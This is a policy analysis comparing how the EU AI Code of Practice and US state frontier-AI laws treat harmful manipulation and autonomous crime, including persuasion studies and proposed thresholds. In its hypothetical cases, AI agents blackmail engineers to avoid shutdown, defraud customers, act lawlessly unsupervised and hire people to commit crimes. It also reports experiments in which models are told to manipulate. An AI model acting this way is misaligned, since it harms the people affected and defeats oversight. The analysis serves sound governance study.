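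*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) describes a similar division in the working groups. Large American developers and people worried about existential risk wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to harms already affecting people's rights. Manipulation was one of the few subjects that could interest both groups, which may help explain why it was kept when discrimination was not.

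### Its basis in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it can include harms that involve no deaths or property loss. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more specific. According to the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which members of the European Parliament sent to the Commission's technology chief, the recital lists "the facilitation of disinformation" among the risks, along with threats to democratic values and human rights. The first draft of the Code used almost the same words.

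However, the recital can't be the whole explanation, because it also names harmful bias and discrimination, which the drafters put on the mandatory list in the first two drafts but dropped from the third. They explained that some serious risks were better left to other rules, including data protection law, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the AI Act's own provisions on AI systems.

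The second draft set out the drafters' criteria for choosing risks: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, developers should be able to assess it or have methods for doing so within reach, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects could be assessed. Hugging Face was more critical, saying the list followed the topics large developers already covered in their safety policies. Both explanations could be true, because those policies were among the main evidence that anyone could assess such risks.

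Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies to finished products and the people who sell or use them, and harm to one person can be enough. A companion app that secretly pressured a lonely man into emptying his bank account could break it without posing any systemic risk. The Code concerns the underlying model and what it makes possible, so signatories have to assess whether their model could run a persuasion campaign, even though that ability alone does not breach Article 5.

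The third draft took its language about changed decisions and significant harm from Article 5. It also offered a rule of thumb that the risk existed unless the developer could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a product built on its model could use the techniques Article 5 prohibits. Almost any fluent chatbot would have failed that test. The final text drops both the rule and the reference to the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, so signatories have to interpret manipulation without them.

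### Why the state laws leave it out

New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk, so California's legislative record is the main place to look for a reason why the state laws don't name harmful manipulation. The most detailed explanation of California's list is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, two months after the final EU Code was published.

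The analysis starts its list of malicious uses with propaganda. It mentions deepfakes already used to try to influence elections, research in which chatbots out-argued humans, and an experiment in which bots posing as real people tried to change minds on Reddit. It warns that such exploitation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. The three harm routes it presents a few pages later do not cover any of this, and it does not explain why.

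The committee does give reasons for including the listed routes. After Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a working group he had appointed wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The committee quotes the report's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already faces from older technology such as search engines. The committee argues that each listed route involves something that used to require an expert. For example, a search engine can point to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can explain how to make a new one.

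This reasoning doesn't clearly rule out manipulation. Like propaganda, theft and extortion are old, yet the law includes them when an AI commits them unsupervised. If a model can hold a tailored conversation with each of a million voters, that also goes beyond what a search engine can do, and the committee's examples support this view. Weak evidence can't fully explain the omission either, because loss of control is on the list even though the analysis describes both it and widespread social harm as less established than other risks.

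The remaining explanations are inferences, and some are stronger than others.

The minimum harm set by the state laws is probably the best explanation for why they omit manipulation, but it isn't complete. Adding manipulation to the routes to harm that the laws list, without changing the minimum, would have had little effect on the cases that worry people most, such as a distorted election. But the minimum did not force the legislature to omit manipulation, because some manipulation could meet it. A campaign that persuaded thousands of people to take a poisonous "cure" could kill more than 50 of them, and the state laws would still not cover it because it fits none of the listed routes.

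Concern about free speech may well have discouraged state legislators from raising the subject of manipulation, though the committee never mentions this concern. The First Amendment protects most political persuasion, including many false statements, so a state that told developers which kinds of persuasion are harmful could expect a lawsuit. However, SB 53 demands much less than a ban. A duty to publish a framework can also raise free-speech problems, but they are usually milder than those raised by a restriction on what a model may say.

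Legislators might have thought that rules on election deepfakes already dealt with harmful manipulation, although the committee cites no such rules in its review of existing law. Those rules would be a poor substitute, because a law about fake recordings does not cover a chatbot that persuades voters in private using only text.

The analysis suggests that manipulation was not removed from the bill as a concession to industry. It lists the changes that the bill's supporters had accepted to reduce opposition, such as lower fines and the removal of independent audits, and dropping manipulation is not among them. The business groups that still wanted amendments objected to the revenue threshold, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but not to the list of harms.

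A more likely explanation is that SB 53 inherited its range of harms from SB 1047. The committee says SB 53 drew on that bill, which it summarises as referring to deaths, bodily harm, damage to property and theft. In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 concentrated on the largest models and lacked an empirical basis, but he did not ask for a longer list of harms. It seems that American legislators were thinking about disasters from the beginning, and that nobody with influence over the text asked them to add threats to democracy. CAIDP had criticised the EU's third draft for making threats to democratic processes optional, yet it registered its support for SB 53, which does not mention them.

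### Does manipulation belong on such a list?

Many critics accept that AI manipulation is dangerous but doubt that a model developer can do much about it. Project DISCO, a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the Code's wording was too broad to assess at the model level unless it was limited to manipulation that depends on high-impact capabilities. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft said that mandatory assessment of manipulation, CBRN and loss of control set developers of open models "an impossible challenge". Hugging Face considered cyber offence the only one of the four risks concrete enough to measure and reduce. Both organisations have an interest in lighter duties, since the association represents large technology companies and Hugging Face depends on open models.

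The point about context is still a good one. The same paragraph about immigration might be a school exercise, a newspaper column or part of a covert foreign campaign, and a developer cannot tell which from the text alone. It can infer much more from a request for help with a nerve agent. A developer that has released its model's weights does not even see the requests.

WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, disagreed, arguing that a developer must address the risk if there is a reasonable possibility that people could use its model to manipulate others, even if it did not design the model for that purpose. The second draft of the Code answered the critics more directly by accepting that a developer might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them. On that view, an assessment is useful even when someone else has to reduce the risk, because it warns regulators and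 the companies that build on the model. The final Code also partly addresses the concern about context by requiring tests that match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools and software around it. This requirement does not settle whether such tests can support a capability threshold.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that large-scale manipulation meets the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models, because people have used long-established language models to spread disinformation. The Code names manipulation, so signatories can't use this argument to leave it out, as they could have if the Code had left them to identify the risk themselves.

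Listing a risk has other practical consequences. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a developer had identified, and that developers could refuse to tell their business customers about optional risks they had not selected. The letter was about fundamental rights generally, but the same reasoning favours naming manipulation.

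There is also a case for leaving the problem to online platforms. Hacker and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to identify and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, and that the Act's scope partly overlaps with the Code's entry on manipulation. A social network can see that 40,000 accounts were created in the same week and post at the same hours, while a model developer may see only unremarkable requests for short messages. The platform is therefore probably better placed to act against a campaign run through fake accounts.

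That advantage disappears when the conversation takes place inside a chatbot. If a model gradually shifts the views of people who consult it every day, or of a minister it advises, there may be no fake accounts or public posts for a social network to find. The model's developer, or the company running the chatbot, may be the only one able to notice the change.

Some defenders of stronger rules think the EU entry does far too little. According to Eunews, Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders, thought the third draft had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information, although harmful manipulation was on its list of mandatory risks. The complaint is understandable because the entry concerns deliberate distortion aimed at particular groups, while press freedom organisations worry largely about the general spread of false or machine-made content, which the first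 draft had covered more directly. WITNESS was more satisfied with the final Code and welcomed its clearer and more comprehensive approach to systemic risk.

The critics are right that the final definition is vague, and in some ways it is vaguer than the third draft's. Under the third draft, a developer could at least have tried to test whether a model changed people's decisions and caused large-scale harm, while "strategic distortion" offers less guidance. But hardly any developer could have met the third draft's standard of proof, and its definition would have excluded a campaign that misled millions of voters without changing their votes.

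## Can a developer measure harmful manipulation well enough to set a threshold?

Developers can now measure fairly well how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions. It is much harder to estimate the harm such a change would do to a country, and the EU Code asks for measurable tiers so that developers can judge whether a risk of that kind is acceptable. Developers can set a threshold for manipulation today, but they would learn less from it than from a threshold for help with biological weapons.

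Harmful manipulation is hard to measure partly because "manipulation" can refer to a model's willingness to manipulate, its success in changing minds, or the harm that follows. These need separate tests because one often occurs without the others. A model might invent a deadline to pressure a customer, who ignores it and buys nothing. Another might use accurate figures to talk a thousand people out of a bad pension scheme, changing their minds without harming them.

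### How often does a model manipulate?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested willingness and success together. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, and a choice between two invented food supplements.

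Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave an opinion again. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. Another third chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option but instructions not to deceive them or make things up. The rest chatted with a version that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Afterwards, the researchers also tested behaviour, for example by asking participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus of about $3.

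To measure how often Gemini used manipulative techniques, the researchers had another language model search its replies for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the public policy chats, where they had checked the second model's ratings against human ratings. Gemini used at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

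The extra manipulation often made no difference. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. On finance, the manipulative version did better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake their bonus. On health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

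Some techniques may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, and disparaging another group was correlated with more. The results are weak evidence about which techniques work, because they are correlations and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

A developer therefore can't use the rate of manipulative replies as a substitute for measuring whether manipulation succeeds. The rate also depends heavily on the model's instructions, which anyone building a product on the model can change. The rate is more useful for checking safeguards, such as whether the model refuses to run a deceptive campaign, than for setting a capability threshold.

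### How far do people's opinions move?

The largest experiments measure success at persuasion in general, whether or not the model manipulates anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The models had instructions to persuade them of a particular position.

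Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved average agreement by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message.

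The best general strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Telling models to do this produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. But the most persuasive versions were also less accurate. In the maximally persuasive set-up, almost 30% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasiveness, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

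Two of the findings make it harder to set a threshold. The first concerns the forecasts that the EU Code requires. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 3.2 points of persuasiveness. Yet they found a 3.5-point difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were similar in size but had different later training. A developer that forecasts from compute alone could miss a jump caused by an ordinary update.

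The other problem is that small models can catch up. The researchers took Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with less than a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The result gives some support to the objection that manipulation is not specific to the most advanced models. A company releasing open weights should therefore also test what its model can do after someone has tuned it for persuasion.

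Lin and colleagues published a related study in *Nature* the same month. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it found that AI could persuade voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Including Poland makes the study useful for the EU, because participants' location made a considerable difference in Google DeepMind's own experiments, where results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A signatory can't assume that a test on British volunteers predicts the effect on voters in Portugal or Latvia.

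### Can AI persuade better than experts?

A shift of 10 points is easier to interpret when compared with what a skilled human could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and several universities collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

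The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

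When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

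The AI also changed behaviour. In one experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, while those who talked to canvassers with fundraising experience gave about 7 pence more.

However, most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found slower decay over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month.

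These results show that frontier models are better than experts at persuading paid participants in text conversations between strangers, but not that they are better at manipulation. The AI in the opinion experiments was instructed to provide information, and a person who changes their mind after hearing good evidence has not been manipulated. None of the experiments measured serious harm, which Google DeepMind's researchers point out would be unethical to cause deliberately.

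### From 12.9 points to an election

A simple calculation shows how much more than a measured shift is needed to support a claim about a population. In a hypothetical referendum with 40 million voters, a Yes campaign uses a model to hold one persuasive conversation with each person it can reach. The effect sizes below come from the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. The calculation treats a one-point shift in average agreement as one person in a hundred switching from No to Yes.

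| Assumption added at each step | Voters who switch |
|---|---|
| All 40 million people have the conversation and vote straight afterwards | 5,160,000 |
| Only 2% of them, or 800,000 people, have the conversation | 103,200 |
| They vote about ten months later, when the effect is 1.9 points | 15,200 |
| The No campaign wins back half of those who switched | 7,600 |

The final figure is almost 700 times smaller than the first. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so 7,600 switches would change it by 15,200 votes, or about 0.04% of all votes cast. This would affect the result only if the referendum were extremely close.

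Each step relies on assumptions that an experiment on the model can't confirm:

- **Reach.** Researchers paid their participants to talk. Most voters would ignore a message from a stranger, and those who replied might be easier or harder to persuade than the volunteers. If a popular chatbot had the same conversation with half the electorate, the number of lasting switches would be 380,000, even before any response from the other side.
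- **Persistence.** The lasting effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the 15,200 switches could be anywhere between 3,200 and 26,400. Timing matters even more. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and 40% of the effect survived, about 41,000 people would switch. Repeated conversations might also keep the effect alive, but the experiments didn't test this.
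- **Counter-persuasion.** The other side could use the same models, journalists might expose the campaign, or friends might argue back. Winning back half is only a guess. The true share could be close to zero if the campaign stays hidden.
- **Votes.** Average agreement can rise because existing supporters become more enthusiastic, in which case nobody switches. Many people also care about an issue without voting on it.

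To find what AI adds, the developer would also have to subtract what the campaign could have done without it. Human persuaders would need about 187,000 hours to hold the same 800,000 conversations at 14 minutes each, or roughly 100 people working full time for a year. A small group probably couldn't pay for that, though a well-funded campaign could, so the labour saved may matter more to a small group than the model's extra skill.

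A correct estimate of the number of switches would still not measure harm, because if the campaign told the truth and identified itself, its success would be ordinary politics. To measure harm, the developer would have to work out how much of the shift came from distortion, and the experiments do not separate the effect of distortion from that of sound arguments.

### Google's exploratory threshold

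Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless set a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which it calls a "critical capability level". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still labels it "exploratory". A model reaches this level if talking to it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

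Google uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model is approaching the critical level. These have an alert threshold set low enough to give some notice. If a model crosses this threshold, staff and outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. They may add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they conclude the model is still far from the critical level. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google releases it only after an internal body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

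A representative told Axios that the tests involve real people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, which Google published with the model. The study reports success as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a participant changes their mind after a chat with the odds after reading the cards.

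These results are hard to translate into a threshold because the same odds ratio can describe very different effects. If 20% of card readers and 33% of chat users reverse their opinion, the odds ratio is about 2. It is also about 2 if the shares are 2% and 4%, although the gap is then only 2 percentage points instead of 13. The comparison also depends on how persuasive the cards are. In the health study they were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why Gemini did badly there.

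Neither Google's framework nor the main text of the study gives an odds ratio, or any other figure, at which a change in beliefs becomes "substantial". The framework doesn't name the high-stakes contexts either. An outsider therefore can't tell from Google's published results whether Gemini is above or below the threshold. The wording for biological weapons is also fairly general, but Google has added a lower "tracked" level there for significant but not severe harm, which it hasn't done for manipulation.

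The tests left out some important forms of manipulation. They covered a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, but not one that writes posts or articles for someone else's influence campaign. They used only text and did not cover vulnerable people, companionship or effects on groups. Google acknowledges that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and Google DeepMind (2026) again called the threshold exploratory when it presented the study in March.

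### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in April 2025. The first version had tracked it. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not include it even among the "research categories", which are for risks that OpenAI wants to study but cannot yet measure well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release.

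To address persuasion, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that tracking persuasion had been one of the strengths of the framework's first version and that similar frameworks lacked it.

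The framework's five criteria for a tracked risk suggest why persuasion was a poor fit. The risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable through the model's capabilities, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A distorted election might cause no deaths, and campaigns could already distort elections before 2021.

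To count a risk as measurable, OpenAI requires a capability test to "closely track" the potential for severe harm. There is good evidence that researchers can measure persuasion, but the referendum example shows why the result may not track harm closely. Increasing the reach from 2% to 50% of voters multiplies the effect by 25, while replacing an elite debater with the best AI multiplies the immediate effect by about 1.6. Reach depends on who uses the model and how, which a developer can observe only after release.

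Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026 in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework lists it among four systemic risks and includes three-tier tables for the other three. Manipulation gets a short paragraph instead, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess this one.

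The 2025 decision therefore still stands in OpenAI's own policy. When OpenAI announced the new document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI now recognises manipulation as a risk for regulatory purposes but has not published a threshold for it.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. A company that sees thousands of linked accounts sending political messages learns something about their reach that no laboratory test could have shown. But monitoring can't help it decide whether to release the model, and wouldn't easily detect a user manipulating a single minister. Monitoring is also only one of five elements of risk analysis in Zacherl's text of the EU Code, and signatories commit to evaluating the model as well. OpenAI's public document is hard to reconcile with that commitment, although the full framework that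 signatories give the AI Office may contain more detail.

### What a threshold could look like now

A defensible threshold would be based on measured persuasive ability, and the developer would state that this is only one part of the risk. Crossing the threshold would trigger stronger safeguards and closer investigation, but would not imply that the model will swing an election.

The developer could start with a randomised experiment similar to the UK ones. The developer would tell the model to use the most effective known strategy, remove any artificial limits on speed, and compare the model with both a neutral conversation and skilled human persuaders. At least some participants should live in the EU and speak different languages. For an open model, the test should include a version the developer has tuned for persuasion.

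One tier could be the ability to outperform expert humans in text conversations. Several frontier models have already reached it, so a developer would have to decide now which safeguards the tier requires. Sensible ones might include checks on customers who run political messaging at scale and tests of whether the model agrees to deceive people or pose as a human.

The EU Code also requires at least one tier that the developer's models have not reached. For example, a model could reach that tier if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lasting effect, measured six months after a single conversation, were above five points. Current models were well below this in the 2026 results from Hackenburg and colleagues, where the upper end of the interval for the lasting effect was 3.3 points. Their follow-up had 2,782 participants and a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so any large developer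 could run a test of this kind.

Five points is a judgement rather than a scientific boundary, and someone more worried about close elections could argue for three. In the referendum example, five points would mean 40,000 lasting switches from 800,000 conversations, before any counter-persuasion. An outsider could check either number, which isn't possible with a word like "substantial".

Developers now release new models every few months or even weeks, and none will wait half a year for a follow-up survey. They could use the immediate effect as an early warning. In the 2026 study, about 14% of the AI's immediate effect lasted. If that share stayed the same, a model would need an immediate effect of around 35 points to have a lasting effect of five. An alert at 20 points would be well below that, but still above any average effect these experiments have measured. The developer would have to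 keep checking the 14% figure, because a model that talks to the same person every day might have a much more lasting influence.

Accuracy deserves its own measure because the EU Code addresses distortion and the most persuasive models tended to make more false claims. A developer could report the share of false claims alongside the shift in opinion. If a new model shifted opinion no more than the last one but made twice as many false claims, the persuasion tier would not change, but the developer would have good reason to tighten its safeguards. However, this measure would miss distortion through selective use of true facts, because no automated fact-checker would count that as an error.

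None of this would work for the high-stakes decision-makers whom the EU Code also mentions. A population average is little help in predicting whether a model could mislead one central bank governor, who knows the subject, has advisers and may use the same assistant for months. A developer could run simulated decisions with former officials, but it would struggle to recruit more than a few dozen, and with so few people even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. For now, a developer can describe scenarios for this group and test its safeguards, but it has no good basis for a numerical tier.

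## What does autonomous crime mean in the state laws, and does the EU Code leave it out?

The EU Code covers autonomous crime in part, but leaves most of the subject to each signatory's judgement. The state laws name murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, and none of the Code's four specified systemic risks matches that description. However, the Code lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can lead to a systemic risk, and its entry on loss of control covers some of the same cases. The largest gap is crime that an agent commits because its user told it to.

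### What each clause requires

SB 53's autonomous crime provision applies when a model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. All three must be missing, so meaningful oversight by one person is enough to take the conduct outside the provision. If a manager reads and approves every threatening email before an agent sends it, the provision does not apply, though the manager may well be guilty of extortion.

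The law doesn't define "meaningful". A clerk who approves 3,000 payments a day at two seconds each isn't really supervising them, and someone who gets a monthly summary of those payments would learn of a theft too late to stop it. The law also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. A developer whose own staff monitor how customers use a model could argue that this is human oversight, but that would be convincing only if the monitoring could have caught the conduct in question.

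A crime is harder to classify when a user orders it and then leaves the agent to carry it out, because the user acted but didn't supervise what followed. The history of the wording suggests that such a crime can count as autonomous. SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, and New York's first RAISE bill both had a separate category of incident in which a model acts "other than at the request of a user". Neither bill put that limit into its crime clause, and SB 53 doesn't have it either. A developer could still argue that telling a model whom to rob, and how, is meaningful intervention, and a more detailed order would strengthen that argument.

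The list of crimes is closed, so arson, kidnapping, bribery, money laundering and destroying evidence are not covered, however much harm they cause. "Theft by false pretense", which means getting someone to hand over property by lying, is listed only as a type of theft.

Even the four listed crimes are defined differently from state to state. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone. New York generally requires an actual injury, while Illinois requires only that the victim reasonably fear being hit. These differences rarely matter because the laws set such a high minimum for harm.

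### How the list became so short

California's legislators started with a much longer list. In the table, the June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the bill that New York's legislature first passed comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

| Text | Human involvement | Crimes | Minimum harm |
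|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The model acts "autonomously" | Any serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| First RAISE bill, June 2025 | "No meaningful human intervention" | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
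| SB 53, September 2025 | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |

The RAISE bill came closest to officially naming the risk. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the bill aimed to protect consumers from "automated crime", among other dangers. New York later replaced its clause with California's.

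SB 53 covers autonomous crime more narrowly than SB 1047 did. It covers a model's conduct only if there was "no meaningful" human oversight, which is harder to prove than SB 1047's "limited" oversight. It also drops SB 1047's final category, for other grave harms of comparable severity, so it has no catch-all for crimes that the drafters didn't think of.

Dropping recklessness and gross negligence removed most forms of manslaughter. Suppose an agent runs a hospital's ventilation, dismisses a series of alarms as sensor faults, and 55 patients die. A human engineer who did this might face a manslaughter charge, but murder would require something closer to a conscious disregard for the patients' lives. The earlier texts could have covered this case, but SB 53 probably doesn't.

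Removing solicitation and aiding from the list matters less than it seems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an agent with a credit card and access to a labour-hire platform could pay or persuade people to commit crimes for it. But under California law, a person who hires a killer is guilty of murder if the killing happens, so an agent's equivalent conduct could still fit the shorter list. The developer might argue that the hired killer provides the "human intervention", but this seems weak because someone who carries out an agent's instructions isn't supervising the agent. The first RAISE bill had a specific rule for harm by an "intervening human actor", which would have made such arguments easier to settle.

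The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the definitions in SB 53 were made narrower to reduce opposition. A closed list is easier for a company to apply than a whole penal code.

### How can a model have criminal intent?

Crimes usually require a state of mind as well as an act. Theft by false pretense requires the person to know that their statement is false, and murder requires intent to kill or extreme disregard for life. The state laws don't specify how to apply these requirements to a model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in many areas of law, since concepts such as intent don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems.

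Suppose an agent that handles billing for a hotel group charges two million guests $600 each for damage to their rooms. In one case, the agent relies on a faulty database that lists all the rooms as damaged. In another, the database shows the rooms are fine, but the agent invents the damage because guests rarely dispute small charges.

One way to read the state laws is to assume the AI had a guilty mind and look only at its conduct. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 did this explicitly by referring in its crime clause to a human "with the requisite mental state". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also focuses on behaviour, arguing that agents acting in the real world will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. On this reading, both versions of the hotel story are theft. The reading is simple to apply, but it treats innocent mistakes as crimes. For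 example, an agent that misplaced a decimal point and gave 60 patients a fatal dose would have committed murder.

Another reading is that a court should infer intent from the evidence, as it does with people. The court would ask what a jury would conclude about a human who had the same information and acted the same way. It could consider whether the agent hid its actions, continued after being corrected, or wrote down a plan to deceive. Under this reading, the hotel agent with the faulty database would be innocent, but the one that invented the damage would not.

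An agent's written reasoning would be useful but not conclusive evidence here. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) distinguishes evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. When Lemieux and Abouzeid write that an agent "believed" something, they are reporting what it wrote in its reasoning, without claiming that it has a mental state.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also object to the word "crime", because it implies intent and culpability that AI systems lack. They prefer to call the systems "deviant". They are proposing terms for criminologists, not interpreting the statute. A developer could still argue that nothing a model does can be theft because it has no mind, but that reading would leave the crime route with no effect, and courts generally avoid such interpretations. The statute includes the phrase "committed by a human" because a model isn't human.

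Inferring intent fits the final wording best, in part because the legislature dropped the phrase that automatically supplied a mental state. But the legislature could have avoided the dispute. A model bill on liability for catastrophic harm from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would bar a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or had characteristics of intent.

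The uncertainty is less serious than it would be in a criminal trial, because the state laws only determine which risks a developer must address. They don't convict the model or give it the legal duties that O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose in an article on "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review*. The choice between the two plausible readings matters mainly for accidents, since a developer that can foresee its agent inventing damage to hotel rooms has to cover that risk on either one.

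### Lawlessness and loss of control in the EU Code

The text that Zacherl reproduces defines a model as lawless if it acts without reasonable regard for either the "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons" or the legally protected interests of the people it affects.

Like the crime route, the definition compares the model with a person, but it is much wider, covering other crimes as well as breaches of contract and privacy law. It also avoids most of the problem of intent, because "reasonable regard" is closer to a standard of care than to a guilty mind. If the hotel agent relied on the faulty database after hundreds of guests had sent photographs of undamaged rooms, it could be lawless even if its conduct wouldn't count as theft.

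The word may have come from research on law-following AI. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and co-wrote the *Fordham* article, advised the AI Office on legal aspects of the Code, according to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). His advisory role makes the connection plausible but doesn't prove that he suggested the word.

In the Code, however, lawlessness is only one of many sources of risk, alongside the ability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight. The Code therefore contains every element of autonomous crime as the state laws describe it, but it never combines them into a risk that every signatory must assess.

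Some autonomous crimes still fall under one of the EU Code's four specified risks. The next table gives hypothetical cases in which an unsupervised agent does enough harm to meet the state laws' minimum.

| Conduct | On the state list? | Closest of the four EU risks |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmails engineers to stop them from shutting it down | Yes, extortion | Loss of control |
| Breaks into several banks' systems and takes deposits | Yes, theft and cyberattack | Cyber offence |
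| Sells two million savers a bond that doesn't exist | Yes, theft by false pretense | Possibly harmful manipulation |
| Turns off a mine's ventilation to save money, knowing that miners are inside | Yes, probably murder | Loss of control, if people could no longer direct it |
| Claims false tax refunds because its user told it to | Probably, theft by false pretense | None |
| Destroys evidence of a killing because its user told it to | No | None |

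Loss of control fits the blackmail case well because the agent is resisting a shutdown. It fits the mine case less well if the operator could have turned the ventilation back on but wasn't paying attention. The invented invoice fraud raised the same doubt.

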